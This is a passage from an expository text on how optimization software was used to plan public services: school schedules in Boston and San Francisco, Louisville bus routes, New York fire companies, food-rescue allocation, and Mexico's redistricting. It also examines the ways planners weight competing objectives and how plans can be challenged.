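One explanation is that the objective left out disruption, which none of the four aims counts. The software could have included it, since Bertsimas and colleagues explored a penalty for moving a school from its current time with the district. But the changes were so large that any such penalty must have carried little weight in the published schedule. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang gave disruption as the reason for withdrawing the plan,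 saying it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The survey could not have revealed this burden, because it asked people how much they liked each start time, not how hard it would be to change. The researchers also rescaled the answers so that everyone's favorite time scored 1 and least favorite scored 0. They had good reason to, since some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. But rescaling made a parent whose ratings ran from 1 to 7 count the same as one whose ratings ran only from 4 to 5, which removed most of the information about how strongly people felt.

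The health aims alone did not require changes of two hours. A high school that started at 7:30 could have met the target by moving to 8:00. But if high schools gave up the earliest slot and no other schools took it, buses would stand idle at that hour. GBH (2017) reported that officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to control transport costs. Parents answered that earlier dismissals would shift costs to families, who would have to pay for after-school programs. The objective included the district's savings on buses but not this added expense for parents.

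Michelle Wu, then a city councilor, called for limiting changes in any school's start time to one hour per year, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). That limit would have prevented any school from moving from 9:30 to 7:15 in a single year. Rerunning the program with Wu's limit would have shown how many more buses it required and how many high schools would have kept their early starts.

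The consultation may also have been at fault. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that the meetings did not make clear how start times would shift for particular families, and that nobody outside the project could try the model. People who supported later high school starts in principle could not have known that their own seven-year-old would start at 7:15. The outcry came only after the district published the individual times, which supports Goodman's view. Joichi Ito, an MIT professor whom Goodman quotes, thought that people would have accepted the schedule if they had understood its aims. That is harder to believe, because an explanation would not have changed anyone's working hours. If the district had shown families draft schedules earlier, they would probably have raised the same objections,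 but in time for the district to change the weights.

Others suspected that better-off families were defending a schedule that favored them. Under the existing schedule, elementary schools did start later in wealthier neighborhoods, with a correlation of 0.78, and poorer high school students were more likely to start before 7:30. White students were the only racial group who most often started between 8:00 and 9:00, and 39 percent of them did. Under the new schedule, about 54 percent of students in every major racial group would have started in that window. MIT team members at the protest noticed that most critics came from wealthier areas. Schools with more disadvantaged students had returned fewer surveys, so their families may have had less influence from the beginning.

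But civil rights groups opposed the schedule too. The Boston NAACP and two other organizations called the decision "not racially equitable" in a joint statement quoted by QUEST, a parents' group. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights argued that lower-income households had less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The district's measure of equity compared the start times each group would end up with but left out the difficulty of adjusting to them. The crowd at an evening meeting is also weak evidence about who would suffer most, because parents who work evenings can't attend. Self-interest may well explain some of the anger, but the disruption left out of the measure explains why both wealthy parents and civil rights groups opposed the schedule.

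Goodman points out that giving more weight to stability would have meant less equity, because keeping schools near their current times preserves existing inequalities. Changing the times gradually over several years might have eased that conflict, but families would have had to adjust more than once.

### Louisville's new routes

In Boston the program produced a workable schedule that many families did not want, but in Louisville, Kentucky, the routes failed. On August 9, 2023, the local district, Jefferson County Public Schools, introduced a new school choice plan, new start times and new bus routes all at once. The district had about 93,000 students and too few bus drivers. The company AlphaRoute designed the times and routes. Its chief executive, John Hanlon, was one of the Boston partners whom Bertsimas and colleagues had thanked.

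The school board later commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, which reconstructs how the district specified the plan. AlphaRoute had sent a spreadsheet asking for the district's objectives and limits. The district's representative put question marks after several answers, and AlphaRoute then noted its own figures.

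| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next trip | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

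A trip with 12 stops and 48 students would spend 20 minutes at stops by the district's figures (12 for stopping and 8 for boarding) and 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's. Most of the district's buses made three trips each morning. If the district's guesses were right and the timetable had no slack, a bus would be 10 minutes behind after one such trip and 30 minutes behind after three. In Boston, the MIT team had padded its timetable by having buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school, even though unloading might take only three.

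The objective also changed between the district and the company. The district asked for more efficiency "in order to improve student experience", with later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In AlphaRoute's notes, the objective became reducing the number of buses and moving most middle and high school start times to after 8:00. Crowding and ride length were no longer part of the objective, though limits on both remained. In the final schedule, 22 middle and high schools kept their 7:40 start.

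A similar problem arose with the district's rule letting buses arrive up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after dismissal. Some district staff believed they had made clear that this was only for exceptional cases, but the plan used it widely. Unless the specification limits or penalizes such an allowance, an optimizer will use it whenever doing so saves a bus, even if a person might read it as a last resort.

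Some of the errors made the task look harder than it was. The district gave AlphaRoute a list of all students eligible for a bus, about 62,700 by the audit's count. State records for the previous year suggest that only about 50,300 rode on an average day. Planning for students who did not ride took up seats and driving time. When the auditors asked about ridership, one district leader said the district relied on "gut feeling".

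AlphaRoute delivered the final routes around July 17, when staff would normally have had finished routes and been making last-minute adjustments. The director of transportation had asked to join the planning team months earlier, but the district had refused. Staff found that the plan omitted most students at two schools and about 1,500 students whom the new choice plan allowed to stay at their old schools. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

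On the first morning, 68 percent of the bus arrivals recorded by GPS came after the bell. The share was 45 percent at schools that started at 7:40 and over 80 percent at those that started at 9:40, as one would expect if each late trip delayed the next. Some of these records may be wrong, because the district had not set up the GPS boundaries around its schools properly. In the afternoon, 16 percent of recorded buses arrived more than 45 minutes after dismissal. WDRB reported that some children did not get home until nearly 10 p.m. The district canceled school for a week.

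AlphaRoute blamed much of the trouble on roughly 5,000 stops that the district had added to its plan without updating travel times. Prismatic Services replied that the district had needed many of those stops to correct the plan. It estimated that 3,000 were for the 1,500 omitted students (one each way), 1,250 for students with a stop in only one direction, 200 for the two missing schools, and 568 for other problems. These estimates total 5,018, almost the entire increase, but neither the company nor the district could say exactly why staff had added each stop. Hanlon disputed the audit's timeline and denied that AlphaRoute had overlooked nearly all the students at two schools (Louisville Public Media, 2024). The district accepted nearly all of the audit's recommendations but criticized how the lead auditor presented them (Louisville Public Media, *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal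 response to transportation audit*, 2024).

District staff had told the school board that their transport system was among the most complicated in the country. The auditors disagreed, pointing to Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which covers a larger area and has slightly more eligible students. It used 519 buses and three start times, while Louisville used about 560 buses and nine. The auditors sketched a simpler plan in which 500 buses would serve elementary schools at 7:40 (60 students per bus), high schools at 8:40 (40) and middle schools at 9:40 (30). They acknowledged that long rural trips could make this difficult.

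The new plan met its main target by cutting the number of routes far below the 770 run in 2021–22. But the district's buses drove 45 percent more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier. Prismatic Services attributed much of the increase to different morning and afternoon routes and to less use of depots, where students change buses.

### The fire companies of 1970s New York

New York City faced a similar shortage in the late 1960s, when fire alarms were rising faster than its budget. Starting in 1968, its fire department worked with the New York City-Rand Institute, a research body connected to the RAND Corporation, on where to station fire companies and how many to send to each alarm.

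Fire companies exist to prevent deaths and damage. But deadly fires are too rare in any one neighborhood to show clearly whether moving a company would lead to more deaths, so the modelers mostly predicted how quickly companies would arrive. They knew that arrival time was a substitute. In *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, Carter and Ignall (1970) discussed using such internal measures as proxies for the outcomes that mattered, and how to deal with loss of life.

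RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) estimates travel time from an area's size, its number of fire companies, the rate of alarms and how long each alarm keeps companies busy. If companies are scattered across an area, the average distance to the nearest free one grows with the square root of the area per free company. Cutting the number of free companies in an area to a quarter therefore about doubles the average distance.

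The modelers looked for areas with short response times, where the city could close a company and still respond as fast as in other areas with the same hazard rating. This approach can miss differences in how often fires occur. Suppose two areas with the same hazard rating each cover 36 square kilometers. The first has nine free companies and 40 fires a month, and the second has four free companies and 10 fires. If the average distance is half the square root of the area per company, it is 1 km in the first area and 1.5 km in the second. Moving one company to the second area makes the distances more equal, at 1.06 and 1.34 km. But the average distance to a fire rises from 1.10 to 1.12 km, because most of the fires are in the area that lost a company. A poor, crowded neighborhood with many fires could have short travel times and look well served on this measure.

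In November 1972, New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to the modelers' own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. In areas with many fires, the city also reduced the number of companies it first sent to alarms that seemed less serious. RAND's 1974 report confirms that the city based its recent changes partly on the travel-time model.

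Critics link these changes and later cuts to the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) attributes the frequency and scale of the fires largely to the cuts the institute recommended. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two urban epidemiologists, had studied the institute's reports since 1973 and considered them pseudoscience. In a later article, *Medical Emergencies and Large Fires*, they called the basis for the company cuts of 1972 to 1976 "scientifically deplorable". According to *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (Halbur, 2010), Joe Flood also blames the cuts for deadly fires in the city's poorest neighborhoods in his book *The Fires*.

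The modelers replied to the Wallaces in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues, 1980). They objected that the Wallaces had been making the same allegations for more than three years, and that the criticism was not really of the paper at issue, in which Chaiken had described how working agencies adopted the models. Peter Kolesar, who co-wrote the reply, later looked back on the work with Linda Green. They describe emergency response as an area where this kind of modeling had considerable success, and note that New York put many of the models into practice.

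Some evidence supports the use of response time. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) examined 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970. Only an estimated 3 to 7 percent had already destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents when the department sent the first company, so a faster arrival could have limited the damage in most cases. But RAND published these initial findings on distance and damage five years after the first closures.

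The six companies closed in 1972 were less than 2 percent of the total, too few to explain a decade of fires by themselves. The Wallaces base their case on all the cuts up to 1976. During those years, the South Bronx was also losing residents, and more of its buildings were being abandoned. Separating these causes would require comparing fire losses in neighborhoods that lost companies with those in similar neighborhoods that kept them.

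## Setting weights and choosing among efficient plans

A school bus plan has to serve several aims at once, such as low costs and later high school starts, and software can't compare two plans until someone specifies how to combine those aims. The four common methods are to weight the criteria and add them up, rank them in order of priority, limit some of them while optimizing another, or map the Pareto frontier and let people choose from it. These methods can produce different plans from the same data, and they leave the decision to different people.

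### Three plans and four methods

Suppose a school district has three possible bus plans. It scores them on cost and on inequity between neighborhoods, and lower scores are better.

| Plan | Cost | Inequity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

No plan beats another on both criteria, so all three are on the frontier. Which one the district gets depends on the method.

| Method | Example | Plan selected | Who usually decides |
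|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Lowest *w* × cost + (1 − *w*) × inequity | A or C | The analyst who sets *w* |
| Ranked order | Lowest inequity, then lowest cost | C | Whoever writes the law or policy |
| Hard limit | Lowest cost with inequity of 7 or less | B | Whoever sets the limit |
| Menu | Every plan on the frontier | A, B and C | The officials who choose at the end |

Under the weighted sum, plan A scores 10(1 − *w*), plan C scores 10*w*, and plan B always scores 6. The scores of A and C add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, which beats B. The district could try every weight from 0 to 1 without finding this compromise. If B had scored 4 on both criteria, it would have won at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On a chart of the two scores, a weighted sum misses any frontier plan that lies behind the straight line joining two others, as seen from the ideal score of zero on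 both.

Squaring the scores before weighting them would let B win when *w* is between 0.36 and 0.64. But it would also make a rise from 9 to 10 count 19 times as much as a rise from 0 to 1, and the district may not think it should.

The effect of a weight also depends on the units being used. At *w* = 0.4 the district gets plan C, but if an analyst restates cost on a scale from 0 to 100 and keeps *w* the same, the district gets plan A. Officials who approve "a weight of 0.4 on cost" may not know what trade-off they have agreed to.

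A ranked order is easier to understand, but the lower criteria only break ties. Suppose the district finds a fourth plan with an inequity of 0.1 and a cost of 1. A rule that puts inequity first would still choose plan C, which costs ten times as much, to remove the last 0.1 of inequity. Analysts can avoid such results by treating nearly equal scores as ties. The published ranking then matters less than how close scores must be to count as tied, which the law may not mention. Utah's voters, for example, ranked the criteria for congressional maps in Proposition 4 but did not say how much compactness a mapmaker could give up to avoid splitting one more county.

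Hard limits are popular with legislatures and courts because anyone can check them, but they don't show how much a stricter limit would add to the cost. If the district lowers its limit on inequity from 6 to 5.9, it has to switch from plan B to plan C, and the cost rises from 6 to 10. Several reasonable limits can also together rule out every plan. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a proposal for drawing school attendance zones, reports that imposing ideal constraints often has this result. It suggests that families and officials use interactive tools to decide which limits to relax, after which the software searches again. Choosing which limit to relax is much like setting a weight, except that people can see what they are giving up.

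An analyst can also use limits to produce a set of plans to choose from, by tightening one limit in steps and recording the best plan at each step. The cheapest plan is A with no limit on inequity, B with a limit just under 10, and C with a limit just under 6. Unlike the weighted sum, this method finds all three.

The main advantage of a menu is that officials can see the consequences before they choose, but this is also a danger if they have a stake in the result. An independent commission might use a menu of district maps to find a sensible compromise, while a legislature could use it to find the map that best protects its majority, then defend that map as efficient. Someone also has to shorten the menu, since adding a criterion almost never removes a plan from the frontier and usually adds more. That person can keep a plan from being considered, as Utah's committee chairs did. A ranking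 or a limit adopted in advance gives self-interested officials less room to choose a plan that benefits them, so it may be the better method when officials have a stake, even though it is crude.

### Weighted sums on Mexican maps

Mexico's National Electoral Institute has used a weighted sum to draw federal districts. Its program adds weighted penalties for unequal populations and irregular shapes, and uses simulated annealing to search for the plan with the lowest total. Researchers compared the program it used in 2017 with one that searched for the frontier directly, by keeping an archive of every plan that no other plan had beaten on both criteria. They ran the official program with 90 pairs of weights in each of 23 states, and allowed both methods the same number of plan evaluations.

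The 90 pairs of weights produced an average of only 15 plans worth keeping, most of them bunched in the middle of the frontier. The other program usually filled its archive of 90, and its plans were more spread out. It did better in 18 of the 23 states on a measure that rewards both good scores and variety.

In the State of Mexico, however, which had 40 districts to draw, the official program found plans that were better on both criteria than every plan the frontier method found. The quality of a menu depends on the search that produced it, and officials who see 90 options may wrongly assume that nothing better exists. The test also can't distinguish gaps in the official program's results caused by the flaw in weighted sums from those caused by an incomplete search.

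### How much do the goals conflict?

Weights matter only when improving one criterion makes another worse. Judges often assume this is normal in districting. When the US Supreme Court closed federal courts to claims of partisan gerrymandering in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), one of its reasons was that nobody could say how mapmakers should "prioritize competing criteria". Stephanopoulos argues in *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs* (2026) that the criteria seldom compete.

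Stephanopoulos, a law professor and one of the inventors of the efficiency gap, worked with two of the researchers behind Tapp and colleagues' ensembles. Their program drew 14.7 billion maps for the congressional delegations and both legislative chambers of seven states. Scoring them all would have taken too long, so they kept every 2,500th map, which left 20,000 in each ensemble and about 5.9 million in total. They scored these maps on compactness, county splits, partisan fairness (the size of the efficiency gap), competitiveness and minority representation.

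In the main ensembles, 105 of the 143 correlations between pairs of criteria were weaker than 0.1. Only four showed a conflict stronger than 0.3. The strongest conflict was in New York's congressional maps, where more competitive plans tended to be less fair to the parties. A separate collection of congressional maps for 44 states, drawn by a different program, gave similar results, although the correlations were stronger in states with few districts.

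A weak correlation among random maps is limited evidence that two criteria don't conflict, though. Suppose the maps fill a circle on a chart of the two scores. The correlation is zero, and most maps are in the middle, where both scores can improve together. But an optimizer searches for maps along the circle's best edge, where raising one score lowers the other.

Stephanopoulos therefore also examined the edges, using the best of the 20,000 maps for each pair of criteria. To measure how steep the trade-off was, he drew a rectangle around the frontier and calculated the share of the rectangle that lay beyond it, where no map in the ensemble reached. A share near zero means that a map can come close to the best score on both criteria at once, and a share above one half means that a compromise gives up a lot on each. For the three bus plans, the share would be 0.6. In the seven states, the share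 was below 0.5 for 137 of 143 frontiers and below 0.25 for 90. In the 44-state collection, it was 0.5 or more for 28 of 192 frontiers, as it would be for the bus plans.

Most of the plans that states had enacted were far from these frontiers. In 114 of the 143 comparisons, at least one computer-drawn map beat the enacted plan on both criteria. In those cases, the enacted plan was typically more than four standard deviations from the frontier, which is far outside the normal variation among the random maps. The congressional map that court-appointed experts drew for North Carolina in 2022 scored well on most measures, but even so, 948 of the 20,000 maps were more compact and split counties less.

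The experts' map also suggests why people who draw districts by hand believe in trade-offs. Stephanopoulos started from it and made 100 successive random changes, each redrawing two neighboring districts, then repeated this 100 times. On average, the maps became steadily less compact and split counties more. Anyone adjusting the experts' map a little at a time would have concluded that it could hardly be improved, because the better maps divided the state quite differently.

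### What optimizers find at the frontier

These frontiers came from random maps, and Stephanopoulos acknowledges that programs designed to optimize might reveal more conflict. Swamy, King and Jacobson built such a program in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Politically Fair Districting* and applied it to Wisconsin's congressional districts. It merges neighboring areas into larger blocks until the problem is small enough to solve exactly. Then it maximizes compactness repeatedly, each time with a stricter limit on one measure of political fairness: the efficiency gap, partisan asymmetry or competitiveness. The same procedure found all three bus plans.

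They found plans that were compact and also did well on whichever fairness measure they had chosen, which agrees with Stephanopoulos. But they described different groups' aims as conflicting, and each of their three frontiers is a list of plans on which more compactness means less fairness, so somebody still has to choose from the list. Each frontier also uses only one measure of fairness, so a plan that is both compact and competitive may be unfair to one party.

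In Borodin and colleagues' maps of Pennsylvania, the nearly proportional plan was much less compact than the most compact one, but still more compact than the state's 2011 map. Both kinds of evidence therefore suggest that a typical legislature could improve its map on several criteria before it had to settle any weights. Once software has made those improvements, the map can only get better on one criterion by getting worse on another, and the choice between them depends on the weights. The weights therefore matter more to a state that optimizes than to one that draws its maps by hand.

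The amount of conflict also depends on the state and the measure. Swamy and colleagues found that most of their plans for Wisconsin, where Republicans had 48.4 percent of the vote, were also roughly proportional. But in Utah, where the vote was lopsided, symmetry and proportionality usually conflicted.

These results concern criteria that a computer can score for a whole map. Stephanopoulos left out communities of interest, such as a valley or an ethnic neighborhood, because no standard measure of them exists. He also left out continuity with earlier districts, which 11 states require or allow mapmakers to consider. Adding continuity could greatly reduce the number of acceptable maps, and its effect on the trade-offs is uncertain. An enacted plan may be far from the frontier because it keeps communities together or because it protects incumbents, and the distance alone doesn't show which.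 Still, the legislature is left to explain its map's poor scores, because the measured criteria probably don't account for them.

Conflict may also be unusually easy to avoid in districting, because there are so many possible maps and they all cost about the same. A county that divides 12 voting machines between two precincts can give one precinct an extra machine only by taking it from the other. Better planning may still help everyone if the current allocation is poor, but a fixed budget makes conflict much harder to avoid.

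### Letting stakeholders build the formula

When a trade-off is real, the people affected could set the weights themselves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations that feed people. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20 percent of recipients received 70 percent of donations. The nonprofit wanted to share the food more evenly but feared this would mean longer drives.

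Over a year, 23 staff members, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organizations took part, and 15 completed every session. They chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, size, recent donations and other factors. A program used each person's answers to work out how much weight they gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever matched their views better, those rules or the program's weights. Ten of the 15 picked the program's weights and five picked their own rules.

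The two methods sometimes produced different weights. One staff member favored poor neighborhoods when writing rules, but gave more weight to travel time when choosing between two recipients, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She said the rules were appealing as an ideal, but kept the version based on her choices. A survey that asks for weights directly may therefore get different answers from one that asks people to choose between plans, and neither set of answers is obviously the true one.

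For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the program combined the rankings by the *Borda rule*. Under this rule, a voter's first choice among three options gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. A human dispatcher then saw the 12 highest-scoring recipients and made the final decision.

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, explains why no such rule can settle the matter neutrally. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining rankings can always satisfy a few reasonable conditions: the group must rank one option above another if everyone does, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result. The Borda rule breaks the second condition. In Lee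 and colleagues' illustration of the rule, one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, so *b* wins with three points to two for *a* and one for *c*. Without *c*, *a* and *b* would tie. Including *c* changes the result even though both voters prefer *b* to *c*, so whoever chooses the options has some power over the vote.

The participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that it should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the staff of the nonprofit that ran the service, 24 percent to recipient organizations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues excluded them because they had no experience of the delivery process and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on the recipient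 organizations' employees to speak for them.

The researchers then ran the combined formula on 1,760 past donations.

| | Human dispatchers | Combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The formula shared food more equally, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip, so the feared trade-off did not appear. Like the enacted district maps, the existing practice was far enough from the frontier that it could be improved on every measure. But this was a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers faced, and real recipients or volunteers might have turned down some of the matches.

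Participation also changed what people knew about each other. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but one staff member began to doubt this after seeing the volunteers' models. One volunteer trusted the organization less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to income and poverty, though she still considered the formula fair.

Few projects give participants this much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 research papers that call their approach participatory, found that most projects consult people about particular settings but do not let them make the key design decisions.

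### San Francisco's school schedules

San Francisco gave the choice to education officials. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had worked on Boston's withdrawn school schedule, joined Zhen Lian in planning new start times with the San Francisco Unified School District. Their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2026), treats the task as both an optimization problem and a policy problem. In a summary of the work, Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because policymakers know the aims but can't solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know enough about the aims.

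The team responded by delaying the choice of an objective. According to the Darden School of Business, where Delarue works, the software searched more than a septillion (10^24) possible schedules for thousands of reasonable ones, and the researchers built these into interactive tools for policymakers. Officials could then work out what they wanted by comparing actual schedules, even if they had never thought about how many extra buses a later start was worth.

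INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the district changed start times across all 133 of its schools in 2021. The Darden School of Business says the district saved more than $5 million on buses and complied with a new California law on start times ahead of schedule.

Unlike Boston's plan, this one went into effect, and the interactive tools may have helped by letting officials reject unpopular schedules before announcing one. But Boston could keep its old schedule when families objected, and the state law prevented San Francisco from doing the same. A district that used the same tools but was free to keep its existing schedule would be a fairer test of the method.

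## Challenging a plan with a better plan: Mexico and the US Supreme Court

Once a planner has published its objective and a plan, the easiest objection to judge is that another plan scores better on the same objective. This is a *challenge within the objective*. Challengers don't have to persuade anyone about values, and anyone with the data can check the scores. Officials can invite such challenges by publishing the formula, letting anyone submit a plan and adopting the one that scores best. Outsiders may well find a better plan than the software did.

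Such a contest can expose a plan that does poorly by the officials' own formula, but it can't help people who object to the formula. In the county that must place one polling place along a road, suppose officials announce that they will minimize the average trip, then choose km 2, where the average is 2.0 km. A resident can submit km 0, with an average of 1.6 km, and the officials must either accept it or explain why not. The contest does nothing for the voters at km 10. A site at km 5 would shorten their trip from 8 km to 5 km, but it would lose because its average is 4.4 km.

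Mexico runs a contest for its federal electoral districts in which a plan can be challenged with a better one. In 2026 the US Supreme Court made a similar comparison of maps the main test in lawsuits over race and redistricting.

### How Mexico's contest works

Mexico elects 300 of the 500 members of its lower house from single-member districts. An independent agency, now called the National Electoral Institute (INE), has used optimizing software to draw them since 1996. Trelles, Altman and colleagues (2021), in *No Accountability without Transparency and Consistency*, describe the procedure it followed in 2013 and 2017:

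1. INE's governing board sets the criteria, ranks them and appoints a technical committee of outside experts in fields such as demography, statistics and optimization.
2. The committee chooses the algorithm and the weights, and the software produces a first plan for each of the 32 states.
3. Each party may submit rival plans through its representatives on a national oversight commission and on the state's own commission. The committee compares these with the computer's plan and selects one.
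4. The parties see the selected plan and may try to beat it in another round.
5. The committee selects a final plan for each state and recommends it to the board, which votes on the map.

The formula gives each plan a score, and lower is better. In 2013 the score combined population balance, municipal boundaries, travel time and compactness. In 2017 it combined only population balance and compactness. According to *Simulated Annealing and Artificial Bee Colony for the Redistricting Process in Mexico*, the 2017 software treated contiguity, travel times and Indigenous population as constraints.

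Most of these choices came from INE and its committee. The constitution bases districts on the census, gives every state at least two and protects the representation of Indigenous communities. Neither the constitution nor the electoral law mentions compactness, travel time or an algorithm. INE ranked population balance first, but at one stage gave it only 40 percent of the weight in the score. It also never put the parts of the score on a common scale, so the 40 percent does not show how much population balance counted. INE lets a district's population differ from the average by up to 15 percent, so a vote in the smallest permitted district can be worth about a third more than one in the largest. Trelles and colleagues were surprised that no party had ever challenged this in court.

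They compare the procedure with one in New Jersey. Since the 1980s, a neutral member of that state's redistricting commission has chosen between the two parties' plans using a score that puts partisan fairness first, so each party has a reason to offer a fairer map than its opponent. Mexico's score ignores party, so its contest rewards maps with balanced populations and compact districts, regardless of how many seats each party would win.

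A party that finds a better-scoring map may also keep it secret if the party would lose seats under it. Its rivals then have a reason to look for the map, but they need the skill to find it. In 2013 the conservative National Action Party (PAN) produced the best-scoring plan by itself in 11 states, while the governing Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) did so in none.

### When the best score lost

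In Mexico City in 2013, the contest worked much as INE described it. The parties improved on the computer's plan in each round, and the final plan had the best score and the support of several parties. In the state of Nuevo León in 2017, the computer's plan had the best score, but INE adopted the plan with the worst score, which it had introduced itself after submissions had closed.

INE had to choose a plan for each state after each of the two rounds of party proposals, a total of 64 choices a year. Trelles and colleagues obtained INE's internal records of both rounds and checked the committee's and INE's choices against the published rules.

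| | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Party proposals | 544 | 463 |
| States where the computer's first plan had the best score | 5 | 23 |
| States that ended up with the computer's first plan | 5 | 9 |
| Choices of a worse-scoring plan that the parties backed unanimously | 1 | 15 |
| Choices of a worse-scoring plan without unanimous backing | 11 | 13 |
| Choices of a plan that INE introduced itself | 1 | 7 |

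The software improved greatly between the two rounds, so the parties found it much harder to beat. Yet INE set aside most of the computer's winning plans in 2017.

Part of the reason was a new rule, criterion 8, which let the parties override the score if they agreed. A plan counted as unanimous if more than one party endorsed it and no party submitted a different one. INE adopted the rule because parties kept raising concerns that the formula left out. In 2004, for example, the governor of Michoacán and all the parties had asked for a plan with a much worse score because they thought it better represented communities in the state capital. In later rounds, parties also cited violence by drug cartels. A plan with a worse score is therefore not always a worse map, and letting people correct the formula together is better than treating it as complete.

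But only the parties could agree to a correction, and they negotiated in private. Yucatán in 2017 is the best-documented case. *How does redistricting matter?* (Trelles, Altman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the computer's plan scored 1.53 on the cost function, where lower is better. In the first round, two parties endorsed it and six proposed alternatives that scored between 1.66 and 1.91. In the second round, all nine parties backed a plan that scored 1.705. The committee still recommended the computer's plan as the one that best met the technical rules, but INE adopted the parties' plan. Party representatives said in interviews that most of the bargaining concerned the state capital, Mérida, where they hoped to make the southern district more competitive. The official justifications included making it easier to recruit poll workers.

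The 13 choices in 2017 that lacked unanimous support are harder to defend, because criterion 8 did not cover them. Trelles and colleagues call the exceptions prima facie evidence that INE broke its own rules, but they found no malfeasance and nothing close to the abuses common in the United States. INE may have had good reasons in some of these cases, but it did not document them.

The main strength of a contest is that published scores make such departures easy to spot. In Nuevo León, anyone with the scores can see that the winning plan had the worst one, without arguing about what a good district looks like. But the public could not have seen this at the time, because INE gave its redistricting software only to the parties and the committee and did not publish the parties' proposals. Trelles and colleagues got the records after both rounds were over, and even then some plans had a score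 but no map.

Mistakes in the software also affected who could compete. In 2013 the version that INE gave the parties failed to enforce a rule about municipalities, so parties submitted plans that broke the rule, and INE later rejected them. Eight of the rejected plans came from the left-wing PRD.

### Few seats changed hands

If parties bargained over maps in private, one might expect them to have gained seats. Trelles and colleagues tested this for both rounds by applying the votes from the 2015 and 2018 elections to four maps: the one in force since 2004, the computer's, the best-scoring one and the one the committee selected.

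The differences in seats were small. With the 2018 votes, the PAN won 54 district seats under the map adopted in 2017, and would have won 53 under the best-scoring map and 52 under the computer's. If the 2017 map had replaced the 2004 map in 2015, the PRI would have gained the most seats, seven, and the PRD would have lost the most, five.

The parties may not have known how little the 2013 map would affect their seats. INE's board never adopted it. Leonardo Valdés, who had led the agency, told the researchers that the PAN negotiated a delay with the PRI because it expected to lose seats under the new districts. The researchers calculated that the PAN would have won 55 district seats in 2015 under either map.

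These comparisons hold votes fixed, although different districts might have attracted different candidates. They also cover only the maps INE considered seriously, not everything the parties tried. So the researchers calculated what would have happened if one party had known the election results in advance and picked its favorite from all the valid proposals in each state. With the 2015 votes, the PRI's best and worst outcomes were 27 seats apart, or 9 percent of the districts. With the 2018 votes, the range was 14 seats for the PAN and 14 for Morena, which won that year's landslide. Manipulation could have mattered in a close contest for control of the chamber, but no party had that much foresight or control.

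The results stayed the same even though, in many states, the computer moved between 20 and 40 percent of precincts out of the district they had been in since 2004. A likely explanation is that the rules left little room to change who won. INE tries to keep municipalities whole, and in 37 districts in 2015 and 48 in 2018, one party's votes in a single undivided municipality were enough to win the district. Trelles and colleagues could not separate the effect of this rule from the effects of compactness, contiguity and where each party's voters live.

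Changing the electoral system would have had a much larger effect, but no party could propose that in a contest between district maps. If Mexico had allocated seats by nationwide proportional representation in 2015, the PRI would have won 53 fewer.

### The 2022 round

INE wrote down more of the rules in advance when it drew new districts after the 2020 census. Its *Reglas para la conformación de una propuesta de escenario de Distritación Electoral* (2021), the rules for submitting and judging plans, let each party submit one plan at the national level and one in each state commission. Parties could move precincts or whole municipalities if they justified each move, but they could not change the weights in the objective function. If a party grouped municipalities differently from the computer, the plan that divided the fewest municipalities would win, and the objective function would only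 break ties. The rules also allowed INE's voter registry office to build the later plans itself, using the comments it had received. In 2017, INE had introduced its own plans without written authority to do so.

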